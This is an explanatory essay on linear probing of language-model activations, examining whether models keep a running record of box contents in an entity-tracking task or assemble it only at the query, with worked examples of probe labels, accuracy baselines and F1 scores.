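# Local and global probes in language models, and what token position reveals about where state is assembled

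## Probes, token positions and the boxes task

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out what information they carry. In a language model, which predicts text piece by piece, a probe takes its input from a particular layer and a particular position in the text. The position matters a lot when the information concerns a changing state, such as what a box contains after several things have gone in and come out. If a probe can recover the contents at one word but not at an earlier one, that is some evidence about when the model combined the information. The strength of that evidence depends partly on the probe and partly on the network's design, which limits what the activations at any word can contain.

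### Tokens, layers and attention

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Most current models are transformers, which start with one vector (a list of numbers) for each token and revise these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector at a token its residual stream, because every layer adds its output to what is already there. That output stays unless a later layer cancels it. The vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, which leaves room for much more than the token's identity. Elhage and colleagues believe that models often reserve parts of the stream for information about other tokens.

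That information has only one way in. Each layer consists of an attention block and a feedforward block, and the feedforward block transforms the vector at one token without any input from the rest. The attention block contains several attention heads, which copy information between tokens. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the contribution of one head to the vector at token i as a weighted sum, which in simplified notation is

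aᵢ₁x₁W + aᵢ₂x₂W + … + aᵢᵢxᵢW

Here xⱼ is the vector at token j output by the layer below. W is a matrix, fixed after training, that determines what kind of information the head copies. The weights a are positive and add up to one. The head computes them from the vectors, so the earlier tokens it draws on most can differ from sentence to sentence.

The sum stops at i, and models with this cut-off in every layer are called causal decoders. They include the familiar systems that generate text from left to right, while some encoders let a token draw on the text to either side. A decoder computes its next token from the final-layer vector at the last token of the prompt. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) points out that a probe at that position therefore reads the same stream from which the model produces its answer, though perhaps at an earlier layer.

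### What the vector at a token can depend on

The vector at token t therefore depends only on the tokens up to t. Before the first layer, it reflects only the token itself and its position. Each layer then computes a new vector at t from the previous layer's vectors at tokens 1 to t. None of those depends on later text, so the new one doesn't either. So if two prompts are identical up to and including token t and differ afterwards, the model's vectors at t are the same for both at every layer, however the model was trained.

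Later tokens can use earlier vectors but cannot change them. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tested 21 decoders on multiple-choice reading comprehension, with the passage placed either before or after the question and options. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with the passage last. When the passage came last, the options' vectors contained no information about it, and the models did hardly better than with no passage. Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points. The last token could attend to both the passage and the options in either arrangement, so causal attention did not make the passage-last version impossible. The models seem to have done worse because they had to do all the comparing at the end, which suggests that computation at earlier tokens can matter for an answer.

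Depth also limits what the model can use from earlier tokens. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an attention head at layer 3, which can read only the representations of earlier tokens at that layer. If the model doesn't finish computing something at an early token until layer 20, lower layers at later tokens can't use it. Updating a record strictly sentence by sentence would therefore use up layers, because each update could begin only above the layer where the previous one ended.

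### Training and scoring a linear probe

To train a probe, researchers run the model on many texts, store the vector at a chosen layer and token, and pair each vector with a label, for instance y = 1 if the peach is in Box 1 and y = 0 if it is not. The model itself stays fixed. A linear probe has one weight for each entry of the vector x, plus a constant b, and estimates the probability of the label as

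p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The product w · x is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which is small when the probe assigns a high probability to the correct label. A threshold on p turns the probability into a yes or a no. If the label has more than two values, such as the number of the box that holds the peach, the probe learns a separate w and b for each value and picks the value with the highest score. The simplest probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) works the same way, except that it averages w · x over all the tokens of a prompt. Comparing positions instead means giving the probe one token's vector at a time.

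Researchers score the probe on texts outside its training set. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) asks how to interpret an accuracy such as 87.8%. The figure means very little without a baseline, because if most objects are absent from most boxes, a probe that always predicts "absent" will have high accuracy. Belinkov also describes a control in which researchers give the probe random labels. A probe that does well on those has memorised its training data, so its score on the real labels reveals less about the model. Linear probes tend to pass this check better than more complex ones, which is one reason to prefer them.

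Even with good controls, a probe's success shows only a correlation. The probe is trained on the stored vectors and the labels, not on the model's own predictions, so the model may not use the information the probe finds. If a probe fails, the information may be absent, present in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick out, or located at a different token.

### The boxes task

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, reported that two language models represent entities and situations as these change through a text. In one test, the text described seven beakers of coloured liquid, and a probe recovered the correct state of about three quarters of the beakers. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, reanalysed this result and found that in 62.7% of cases the beaker was still in its initial state. In many others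 it was empty, often after an instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker", which is enough to determine the outcome. Only an eighth of the cases required the history of the beaker, and on those the probe was right 3.1% of the time.

Kim and Schuster designed the boxes task to rule out such shortcuts. A program sets up seven boxes and fills them from a list of 100 everyday nouns (book, rock, brain), with at most three objects to a box. It then randomly samples twelve operations, allowing only those that are possible in the current state. There is no "empty the box" operation. The model has to complete the phrase "Box n contains" for every box, once after the initial description and again after each operation, which makes 7 × 13 = 91 questions per scenario. Because the program assigns objects to boxes at random, knowing where things usually belong doesn't help.

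*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the task that says "The apple is in Box 1" instead of the original "Box 1 contains the apple". This wording stops a model from answering by repeating whatever followed the same words earlier in the text. It also puts the object before the box number in every phrase, so the vector at the number can include information about the object and the operation.

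The worked example uses each operation once. PUT adds a new object to a box, REMOVE takes an object out, and MOVE transfers one between boxes. The prompt ends with the query phrase "Box 1 contains the".

| Box | Initial description | After PUT (watch, into Box 1) | After REMOVE (jar, out of Box 2) | After MOVE (apple, from Box 0 to Box 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | apple | apple | apple | nothing |
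| 1 | peach | peach, watch | peach, watch | peach, watch, apple |
| 2 | clock, jar | clock, jar | clock | clock |
| 3 | television | television | television | television |
| 4 | brain | brain | brain | brain |
| 5 | book | book | book | book |
| 6 | pin | pin | pin | pin |

The correct completion names the peach, the watch and the apple, in any order. Boxes 2 to 6 each end with one object, and Box 0 ends empty. The text mentions nine objects, but the jar is in no box at the end. A query about Box 0 would be awkward because "nothing" cannot follow "the". Tang and colleagues leave empty boxes out of most of their experiments.

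In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) consider the boxes task closer to a puzzle or a computer program than to ordinary reading, and they wrote short stories in which people carry objects from place to place. Two models with about 70 billion parameters scored near the maximum on these stories at every level of complexity, while human readers with 40 seconds per story averaged 75% when they had to recall the location unaided. In *MET-Bench* (2025), another entity-tracking test, Claude 4.5 Opus in its reasoning setting scored between 97% and 100% on the text-only tasks. There is little doubt that good models can follow objects through a text, but correct answers do not show how they do it.

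### A running record, or an answer on demand

For any one scenario, the seven possible prompts are identical until the box number in the query ("Box 1 contains the", "Box 4 contains the"). Every vector up to and including the word "Box" in the query is therefore the same whichever box is queried. These vectors cannot indicate which box that is, but they could already encode the contents of all seven.

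The model may update a record of the boxes as it reads. After the PUT phrase, some part of the activations would represent Box 1 as holding a peach and a watch. By the end of the MOVE phrase, the activations would represent the whole last column of the table, and the model could answer the query by selecting a row. Tang and colleagues state this hypothesis in terms of a single vector that encodes every box. The record could also be scattered, with the contents of each box stored at the phrase that last changed them.

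Alternatively, the model may leave each piece of information at the tokens where it appeared until the query names a box. Attention heads in the query phrase would then gather the peach from the initial description, the watch from the PUT phrase and the apple from the MOVE phrase, so the model would first assemble the contents of Box 1 at the end of the prompt. Because the query doesn't ask about Box 2, the model would never work out that it holds only a clock. Tang and colleagues concluded from their probes that the models they studied work this way.

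Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, and at most tokens, most of the record of what the boxes hold is useless for that. After "Remove the jar from Box", the jar's location helps, but the contents of Box 4 do not. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) identifies two ways a model may come to represent such information anyway. In pre-caching, a token's vector carries information because attention at later tokens can use it, and training rewards those later predictions. In circuit sharing, the model learns a computation where it is useful and performs it everywhere, because it applies the same parameters at every token.

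Rofin and colleagues examined both routes in a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello, where some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. The direct reward from the next prediction had no clear influence on how the model represented those squares, but pre-caching and circuit sharing both had a positive influence. The network was small and learned only one game, and training on ordinary text may do less to encourage a full record. In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wu and colleagues (2024) found little pre-caching in small language models such as GPT-2 but more in larger ones. Their alternative, the breadcrumbs hypothesis, is that the features most useful for the present token also happen to be the ones useful for later tokens.

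The right method for reading a model's state from its activations depends on whether the model keeps a running record or gathers facts on demand. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, hope to extract a model's picture of its input as a set of propositions, such as that Greg is a nurse, and to use these to catch answers that are unfaithful to the text. If the model keeps a running record, such a monitor could inspect any box at any time. If the model gathers facts on demand, a probe in the middle of the text may find no usable contents for a box, even though the model would answer correctly about that box a moment later. A probe at the end may succeed only because the question prompted the model to assemble the contents.

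Probes informed by the findings of Kramár and colleagues already screen requests to Google's Gemini for help with cyberattacks. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) illustrates how much the reading position can matter. Its probe reads at the last token and separates prompts that test a model from prompts that come from real use. On five models it worked best in the middle to late layers. On a sixth, Nemotron3-49B, it was near chance everywhere except in the first few layers, and for that model the researchers also report a score averaged over all the tokens of the prompt.

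## Choosing what the probe predicts: every box, the queried box, or mere mention

Researchers testing whether a model keeps a running record must choose what the probe predicts. Tang and colleagues compared three kinds of label at the same token. Their global probes predict where each object is, whichever box the prompt asks about. Their local probes predict only what is in the queried box, and their mention probes predict only whether the text has named an object. The comparison is easy to misread, partly because the scores are on different scales and partly because "local" and "global" have several meanings in work on language models.

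### Four meanings of "local" and "global"

Tang and colleagues use "local" and "global" to describe whether the label covers one box or all of them. This choice can change the score greatly even when the probe and the activations stay the same. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* scored one probe both ways on the seven beakers. With the model T5, the probe got 75.5% of individual beakers right, but it got all seven right in only 14.3% of cases. If errors on different beakers were independent, the expected figure would be 0.755⁷, or about 14%, so the score for the whole state adds almost no information to the score for single beakers.

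"Local" and "global" can also describe how much of the text a probe reads. Like many papers, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tries several options. One probe scores only the last token, while others score every token and then take the mean, the maximum, or the highest average within a sliding window. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that pooling can recover a signal that no single position retains, because the vector at one token compresses and filters the earlier text. How much a probe reads is independent of how much its label covers. For example, the labels for Tang and colleagues' global probes cover all seven boxes, but the probes read a single token.

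In a third sense, information about an entity is local if it is stored at the tokens that mention the entity. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* tested this with separate probes at each word of the opening description. Probes for a beaker's final state did best at the words about that beaker, especially the colour word. At the words about another beaker, they barely beat 32.4%, the score for always predicting a beaker's most common final state. The effect was much weaker in a text game, where reading T5's activations at mentions of a random other entity lowered accuracy only from 94.6% to 93.2%. T5's encoder lets early words reflect later text, but in the causal decoders that researchers test on the boxes task, the activations at "the peach is in Box 1" cannot reflect the later arrival of the watch.

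Finally, "local" can mean relevant at this point in the text rather than held throughout it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) identified directions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions such as "calm" and "desperate". Activity along these directions followed the emotion relevant to the present context and the upcoming words, and did not persistently track the emotional state of any one character, including the assistant. The model can still follow a character's state, because attention at later tokens can draw on earlier ones. Likewise, if the vector at one token lacks the location of the television in the boxes example, the model may still be able to retrieve it from another token.

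### Three sets of labels at one token

Tang and colleagues gave all their probes the vector at the final "the" of the query phrase, from which the model predicts the first object in its answer. Each of the three sets contains 100 linear probes, one for each noun in the vocabulary. A global probe chooses among eight options, Boxes 0 to 6 and "not present". The local and mention probes are binary. For the worked example, which ends with "Box 1 contains the", the correct outputs are:

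| Object | Global: which box? | Local: in the queried box? | Mention: named in the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| peach | Box 1 | yes | yes |
| watch | Box 1 | yes | yes |
| apple | Box 1 | yes | yes |
| clock | Box 2 | no | yes |
| jar | not present | no | yes |
| television | Box 3 | no | yes |
| brain | Box 4 | no | yes |
| book | Box 5 | no | yes |
| pin | Box 6 | no | yes |
| each of the other 91 nouns | not present | no | no |

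If the query were about Box 4 instead, only the local column would change, to "yes" for the brain and "no" for everything else. The global labels are the same for every query, so a probe can learn all of them only if the vector encodes facts about boxes other than the queried one. The mention labels also include objects in other boxes but don't depend on where anything is, so they serve as a baseline for whether the vector at "the" carries any information about those objects.

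Most of the labels are negative. In this example, local probes that always output "no" would be correct for 97 of the 100 objects, and global probes that always output "not present" would be correct for 92. Tang and colleagues therefore also report non-trivial accuracy, which leaves out objects that the text never mentions. On the remaining nine objects, these local and global probes would score 6/9 and 1/9. Non-trivial accuracy is less useful for the mention probes because every object it counts has the label "yes". A probe that always output "yes" would score 100%, and only the accuracy over all 100 objects would reveal the problem.

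The imbalance affects training too. A particular object is in the queried box in only one or two prompts out of a hundred, so an ordinary probe could achieve a low loss by nearly always predicting its absence. To prevent this, Tang and colleagues weight each class by the inverse of its frequency, which makes a missed "yes" add far more to the loss than a false alarm. Favouring the common class then no longer helps a probe that extracts nothing useful from the vector. They therefore put chance at about 0.5 for the binary probes and about 0.12 for the global ones, which have eight options.

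Their main results come from CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model with extra training on code, which tends to improve entity tracking. They repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-70B. For both models, they trained separate probes at every layer, so they could have detected a record that existed only in the middle of the network.

In CodeLlama-13B, the global probes' non-trivial accuracy was consistently above chance but stayed below 0.3 at every layer, while the local probes reached nearly 0.9. The mention probes also had high accuracy, which Tang and colleagues take to mean that the vector contains some information about the whole scene, but that this information isn't organised by box. Global accuracy was also low in Llama-3.1-70B.

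### From the scores to "gathered when asked"

Tang and colleagues take these scores as evidence that the model gathers facts on demand. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

- If the model kept a running record, the vector at "the" would encode the contents of every box.
- If the vector encoded them, linear probes could recover them.
- The global probes did not recover them, so the model keeps no such record.
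- The local probes did recover the contents of the queried box, so the model must have gathered these for the query.

The weakest part of the argument is the link between a running record and the vector at "the". By that point the model needs only the contents of Box 1, and it could keep the rest of the record at earlier tokens, where attention can reach it. A low global score at "the" is therefore evidence that the model doesn't carry the complete record forward to its answer, but it is much weaker evidence against the model keeping the record at earlier tokens and retrieving only the contents of Box 1.

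The success of the local probes doesn't show when the model assembles the contents of a box either. "The" comes two words after the box number, so both accounts predict that the contents of Box 1 will be there, whether the model fetched them from a finished record or combined them on the spot. Distinguishing the two requires reading the activations at earlier tokens. Tang and colleagues tried the other tokens of the query phrase and the full stop before it, and found that "the" gave the best results.

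The local scores do at least seem to reflect information from the text. In other settings, probes can succeed by relying on fixed word associations. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) examines probes that recover real-world variables such as places and times from a model's activations. Once the correct entity was known, its fixed associations with other words were enough to reproduce most of the probes' performance. The paper cautions against treating successful decoding as evidence of internal states, though it doesn't deny that models may have them. This explanation is less of a concern in the boxes task, because objects are placed at random and a television has no usual box.

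A shortage of training data could also make the global probes fail. Tang and colleagues trained on a subset of about 5,000 prompts. Their settings imply that the boxes start with a little over nine objects in total, drawn from 100 nouns, so the television is in Box 3 in only about 70 of the prompts. But the television is in the queried box about as often, and the local probes learned something from those examples, so scarcity alone doesn't explain the gap between local and global probes. A global probe does, however, have seven such rare classes to learn, while a local probe has one.

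### Scores on different scales

The contrast between 0.9 and 0.3 exaggerates the difference between the probes. The size of the exaggeration depends on what share of the mentioned objects is in the queried box. An object that is still in some box has a one in seven chance (about 0.14) of being in any given box. REMOVE operations lower the share because the text still mentions the removed objects, while leaving out prompts about empty boxes raises it. A reasonable round figure is 0.15.

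Now take a global probe that guesses at random among its eight options, and score it only on whether it correctly places the object inside or outside the queried box. It would be right with probability

0.15 × 1/8 + 0.85 × 7/8 ≈ 0.76

The same guesses that score 0.12 on the global scale would score 0.76 on the local one, and a local probe that always output "no" would score about 0.85. The local probes' accuracy of nearly 0.9 is much less impressive compared with 0.85 than with a chance level of 0.5.

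Tang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that non-trivial accuracy can overstate the performance of probes that mostly predict absence, so they also report recall and precision. At "the", the local probes in CodeLlama-13B had a non-trivial accuracy of 89%, but they found only 63% of the objects in the queried box (recall), and 57% of their "yes" outputs were correct (precision). Random "yes" outputs would be correct at most about 15% of the time, so the vector does contain a good deal of information about the queried box.

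The global score needs a different benchmark as well. Suppose the vector at "the" encoded the contents of the queried box and nothing about where the other objects are. Tang and colleagues don't calculate what the global probes would score in that case, but a back-of-the-envelope estimate is possible. The probes could get the 0.15 of objects in the queried box right. For the remaining 0.85 they could exclude that box and guess among the other seven options:

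0.15 + 0.85 × 1/7 ≈ 0.27

That is very close to the measured ceiling of just under 0.3. The queried box can therefore account for nearly all of the global probes' margin over chance, so the margin is not evidence of a partial record of the other boxes.

The estimate could easily be off by several points. It may be too high because it assumes that the probe makes full use of the vector, which a linear probe may not do. To output "Box 3" for the television, the probe has to combine two facts, that the television is in the queried box and that the queried box is Box 3, and a weighted sum can't always combine them. The estimate may also be too low, because the seven remaining options aren't equally likely and a well-trained probe might beat one in seven. The result therefore doesn't rule out faint information about the other boxes, but it is evidence against their contents being as readable as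 those of the queried box.

A fairer comparison would keep the question binary and change only the box. From the same vector, one set of probes would predict whether each object is in the queried box, and another whether it is in the next box. Both sets would have nearly the same share of positive labels and the same chance level. Researchers could also keep the eight options but score only the objects outside the queried box. If the model gathers facts only on demand, probe accuracy should then be about one in seven.

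### A record that linear probes miss

A model could encode the whole state in a form that no linear probe can read. The local and mention probes make this less plausible, because they show that the vector linearly encodes both containment and the presence of irrelevant objects. It would be a little odd if the model encoded the contents of Box 1 linearly and the contents of Box 4 differently at the same token. However, this argument assumes that networks encode similar information in similar ways, which they don't always do.

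Interventions provide a test that doesn't need a linear probe. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) used prompts in which Boxes R, S and T hold a rabbit, a sock and a toy, followed by an instruction to swap the contents of two boxes and a question about one box. If the model updates its whole record at the swap, the vector at the full stop after the instruction should represent the new arrangement. To check this, they ran the model on a second prompt with a different arrangement, copied the vector at the full stop from that run into the original run, and asked about each of the three boxes.

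A vector that held the complete arrangement should have pushed all three answers towards those of the second prompt, however the model encoded it. The copied vector affected only the answer about the box that the swap made relevant. Copying the vector at the colon just before the answer had a stronger effect, and it worked for all three boxes. Oh and Demberg infer that information about the swap exists before the question, but that the model applies it mainly when it retrieves an answer. They also found that the model retrieved the sock, the correct answer about Box R, from where the text first mentioned it, not from an updated representation of the box.

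This is good evidence against a complete record at the full stop, but an intervention can detect only information that later computation uses. And if the model also keeps the old arrangement at several other tokens, replacing one vector may not change the answer.

### A record spread over many tokens

If the model spreads its record across positions in the text, no probe at a single position can recover all of it. The global probes of Tang and colleagues each read a single vector, so they don't test this directly. The team addressed it with further probes at the operation phrases, which could not reliably recover even the contents of the box that each phrase had just changed.

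A probe could instead read many tokens together, but with that much access it may do the tracking itself. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) illustrates this with stories from bAbI, a collection of artificial reasoning tasks, in which four people carry three objects between six rooms. When Mary picks up the football and walks to the garden, the football goes with her, even though the sentence about walking doesn't mention it. A linear probe that read the vector at the end of each sentence in Qwen2.5-7B predicted the objects' locations with 42.0% accuracy.

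Liu then built a decoder that reads the sentence endings in order. One part of it estimates where each person is and another estimates who holds each object. Both carry their estimates forward from sentence to sentence, and use the current vector to judge whether something has changed. A fixed rule combines the two:

- If somebody holds the object, its location is that person's location.
- If nobody holds it, its location is the same as after the previous sentence.

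The decoder reached 98.1%, and a version that used only the text so far reached 97.3%, so the high score did not depend on looking ahead. However, the 98.1% is no evidence that the model had tracked anything, because the decoder could reconstruct the state from the words without the model's computation. In a control, Liu replaced the model's activations with the input embeddings of the current sentence, which are the vectors for its words before the first layer, and the same decoder scored 98.5%.

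Most of the improvement came from the decoder's memory. A version with the same rule but no memory for its estimates of people and holders scored only 46.2% and placed people correctly 50.9% of the time. It used a small neural network with a hidden layer of 512 units, so it could pick up some patterns that a linear probe would miss. Even this more flexible probe could not read the full state well from one token in these stories. That fits Tang and colleagues' result, although the task and model differ.

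Pooling can still be informative if researchers run the same decoder on the input embeddings and measure the difference. In Liu's experiment the difference was slightly negative. For the boxes task, a decoder that can store object locations and apply PUT, REMOVE and MOVE could probably also compute the answer from the words alone. The probe needs enough access to find scattered information but not enough to compute the answer itself, and it is hard to be sure that it meets both conditions.

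### Models that often answer wrongly

The models in Tang and colleagues' experiment were not very good at the task. The probes used zero-shot prompts, which contain the description, the operations and the start of the answer, but no instructions or solved examples. Tang and colleagues also measured how often the models named exactly the right set of objects. Each row below gives percentages for a given number of operations that affected the queried box.

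| Operations | CodeLlama-13B, zero-shot | CodeLlama-13B, zero-shot, no empty boxes | Llama-3.1-70B, zero-shot | Llama-3.1-70B, two solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 12.6 | 28.8 | 91.3 |
| 2 | 23.1 | 28.5 | 56.3 | 73.7 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 9.7 | 26.5 | 72.0 |
| 4 | 11.6 | 16.0 | 43.3 | 65.5 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 9.2 | 29.8 | 69.4 |
| 6 | 9.6 | 12.9 | 49.7 | 67.4 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 26.4 | 57.3 |

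If a model gets most answers wrong, it may fail partly because it keeps no running record, and the absence of that record would tell us little about how a competent model succeeds. Tang and colleagues give three reasons for studying CodeLlama-13B with these prompts anyway. Short prompts make the experiments feasible. The local probes' results suggest that the model computes the contents of the queried box. The model also handles single operations well if we count only the first object it names, which was correct in about 91% of prompts with one PUT and 84% of those with one REMOVE.

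The figures for the first object are relevant to the objection, though the saving in computation is not. Requiring the exact set is strict, and CodeLlama-13B often gave part of the right answer. After a single PUT, it tended to name either the objects from the initial description or the newly added ones, but rarely both. This looks more like incomplete retrieval than the loss of all information about the box. Even so, the probes' labels describe the correct state of the world, so a probe trained on them can fail when the model has that state wrong, even if the model has a complete record of its mistaken version.

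The replication on Llama-3.1-70B helps only a little, because those probes also used zero-shot prompts. The same model was far more accurate with two solved examples, but Tang and colleagues suggest that such examples may also change the mechanism. They found signs of this in CodeLlama-13B. In zero-shot prompts, removing an object from another box had a stronger effect when that box was close to the queried one in the text. With two examples this pattern largely disappeared, though it persisted in Gemma-2-9B. If the mechanism does change, the zero-shot probe results may not carry over to two-example prompts, where Llama-3.1-70B does well.

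Some of the best evidence on this point comes from models that answered correctly. Oh and Demberg tested four models, counting an answer as right if the correct object scored highest among the candidates. Gemma2-9B and Gemma3-12B were right every time, Llama3.1-8B 99% of the time and Llama3.2-3B 71%. The detailed mechanism differed between the Gemma and Llama families, but Oh and Demberg concluded that these models combine information about the swap with the original contents at retrieval. A model can therefore answer correctly without a full update. However, Oh and Demberg's task was much easier than Tang and colleagues', with a single swap among three boxes in the main experiments and a second swap in an extension. Neither study examined a model that reliably answers correctly after a dozen operations, where a running record would be most useful.

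## Choosing the token: operation phrases, the box number and the word "the"

Researchers can't tell from scores at the final "the" alone whether the model keeps a running record of the state or gathers it on demand, so they have to compare them with scores at earlier tokens. In the boxes prompts, there are five obvious places to probe: the box number in each operation phrase, the full stop after the last operation, and the box number, "contains" and "the" in the query phrase. The model has seen a different amount of text at each, so a low score doesn't mean the same thing at every token.

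### What the vector at each token can contain

"Put the watch into Box 1" ends with the number, so the vector at "1" can draw on the operation, the object and everything earlier. If the model keeps a record of the boxes' contents, this is a natural place to update it, and a probe should find both the watch and the peach that was already in the box. The query comes later, so it could not explain a success here. Recovering the peach would be much better evidence than recovering the watch, because the phrase names the watch, and the model could link it to Box 1 without any memory of what else is there. A MOVE phrase has two numbers. An up-to-date record would show Box 0 as empty after "Move the apple in Box 0" and three objects in Box 1 after "to Box 1". Failure at these numbers would be evidence against a record stored there, but the model might keep one at another token.

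By the full stop after the last operation, the model has seen every fact about the boxes, so it could already have a complete record of their contents. Global probes are the right test at this token. Local probes must do badly there because the label "in the queried box" depends on a number that hasn't appeared yet. Even if the vector held a perfect record of the example, a local probe could only identify the eight objects that are still in some box, and "yes" would be correct for each of them in only one query out of seven. Across the seven queries, 8 of its 56 "yes" outputs would be correct, a precision of 14%. The same limit applies at the word "Box" in the query.

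The box number in the query is the first token at which the model can identify the relevant box. If a local probe succeeds here, the model has already retrieved or assembled the box's contents, but the result doesn't show which. If the probe fails, the model probably does this at a later token, since here it only has to predict the word "contains".

Every prompt follows the box number with the same two words, "contains the", so they add no facts about the boxes. If a probe does better at "the" than at the number, the model must have computed something in between. This makes a comparison within the query phrase cleaner than one between the query and an operation phrase. Success at "contains" would mean that the model has the contents available one word before it has to name an object. If the probe succeeds only at "the", the model may retrieve the objects only when it is about to name one.

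### Scores at three of the tokens

Tang and colleagues trained 100 binary probes at the box numbers in operation phrases, using the contents of that box up to and including the current phrase as labels. They trained another set at the number in the query and compared both sets with the local probes at "the". The first three scores below are theirs, in percent. F1, a standard summary of recall R and precision P, is calculated here as 2RP / (R + P).

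| Model | Token | Non-trivial accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | box number, operation phrase | 88 | 29 | 13 | 0.18 |
| CodeLlama-13B | box number, query | 77 | 36 | 9 | 0.14 |
| CodeLlama-13B | "the" | 89 | 63 | 57 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | box number, operation phrase | 85 | 51 | 15 | 0.23 |

Probes at the operation phrase are almost as accurate as probes at "the", but their F1 is less than a third as high. Tang and colleagues conclude from the recall and precision that the model gathers a box's contents only after the query phrase. For Llama, they report recall and precision only at the operation phrase, so the size of the gap in that larger model is unknown.

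Tang and colleagues report only that "the" did better than "contains" and the full stop after the last operation. They don't give separate scores, so it isn't clear whether the contents become readable gradually across the phrase or all at once at "the". If the comparison included the global probes, the result at the full stop is evidence against a complete record in that one vector, because the probes should have done at least as well there if the model had finished its record before the query. If it included only the local probes, "the" was bound to do better.

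### Why accuracy hides the difference

The example text mentions nine objects, and there are seven boxes to ask about, which makes 63 pairs of box and object. Only 8 of these pairs are true, because Box 1 holds three objects and Boxes 2 to 6 hold one each. A probe with no information about the boxes could score 87% by always predicting "absent", which is correct for the other 55 pairs. CodeLlama's 88% at the operation phrase is barely above that baseline, and its 77% at the query number is below it.

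F1 avoids this problem because it ignores correct "absent" outputs. In terms of counts, it is

F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + false alarms + missed)

so a probe that never says "yes" scores zero. The next table uses invented counts for the 63 pairs, chosen to come close to the measured scores at each token. It also includes false alarms about the 91 nouns that the text never mentions.

| Probe | Found (of 8) | False alarms, mentioned objects | False alarms, other nouns | Accuracy on the 63 pairs | Recall | Precision | F1 |
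|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "absent" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87% | 0% | none | 0 |
| Resembling "the" | 5 | 4 | 0 | 89% | 63% | 56% | 0.59 |
| Resembling the operation phrase | 2 | 1 | 12 | 89% | 25% | 13% | 0.17 |
| Resembling the query number | 3 | 9 | 21 | 78% | 38% | 9% | 0.15 |
| "Yes" to every mentioned object | 8 | 55 | 0 | 13% | 100% | 13% | 0.23 |

The probes on "the" and on the operation phrase have the same accuracy, with seven errors each on the 63 pairs, but one finds five of the eight objects and the other finds only two.

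The table has a column for other nouns because Tang and colleagues compute accuracy over mentioned objects but recall and precision over all 100. Including unmentioned objects doesn't change recall, since the text mentions every object that is in a box, but it makes a large difference to precision. If the true pairs are more than about a tenth of the total, the published scores imply that most of the false alarms at both box numbers concern objects the text never mentions. Scored on mentioned objects only, the three invented probes would have F1 scores of 0.59 at "the", 0.36 at the operation phrase and 0.30 at the query number. "The" still does best, but the gap is roughly half as large. Part of the published difference therefore reflects how well a probe can tell mentioned objects from unmentioned ones, which is unrelated to what each box contains.

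The last row of the table gives a baseline F1 of 0.23, for a probe that detects only which objects the text mentions and predicts "yes" for all of them. Both of CodeLlama's scores at the box numbers are below that, and Llama's only equals it, so these scores are no evidence that the vectors there encode the contents of a box.

The recall at the operation phrases may also be simply what a probe gets from reading only the current phrase. The three operations in the example contain four box numbers, and the correct contents at these numbers add up to six objects: the peach and the watch at the first, the clock at the second, none at the third, and the peach, the watch and the apple at the fourth. Such a probe would find the watch when it goes in and the apple when it arrives, which is two out of six, or 33%. CodeLlama's 29% is close to that. Llama's 51% is higher, but its probes also raised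 more false alarms about mentioned objects, so the extra recall may come partly from guessing. Recall on objects that an earlier phrase put in the box would show whether the probes read more than the current phrase, but Tang and colleagues don't report it separately.

### The last-layer objection

The operation-phrase result has a more serious weakness because Tang and colleagues trained those probes only on the last layer. They chose it because the probes at "the" had done best around the final layers, but the best layer at "the" may be a bad one at other tokens. They also seem to have used only the last layer at the query number.

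*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the vector at a token has to both predict the next token and supply information that later tokens read. The last layer's output is used only for prediction, because attention reads only from lower layers. Training therefore doesn't push the model to preserve a record there, although some of it may survive because nothing has cancelled it.

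Reading the last layer gives "the" an advantage, because the next word is one of the objects in the box and predicting it requires knowing the contents. The next token is a full stop at the end of an operation phrase and "contains" after the query number, and neither prediction requires the contents. The advantage is therefore unrelated to where the model first assembled them.

Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, measured how quickly stored information can disappear across layers. Kim used linear probes to recover the token before the current one from a 12-layer transformer. The probes' loss rose from 2.16 at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12, so the typical probability they gave to the correct token fell from about 12% to 2%. Kim also trained models with separate networks for storing context and for predicting, and found that the storage network kept the information through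 its top layer while the prediction network gradually lost it. The models were small, and the previous token's identity is much simpler than the contents of a box. Still, a probe on the last layer of the ordinary transformer would have badly underestimated the information available two layers earlier.

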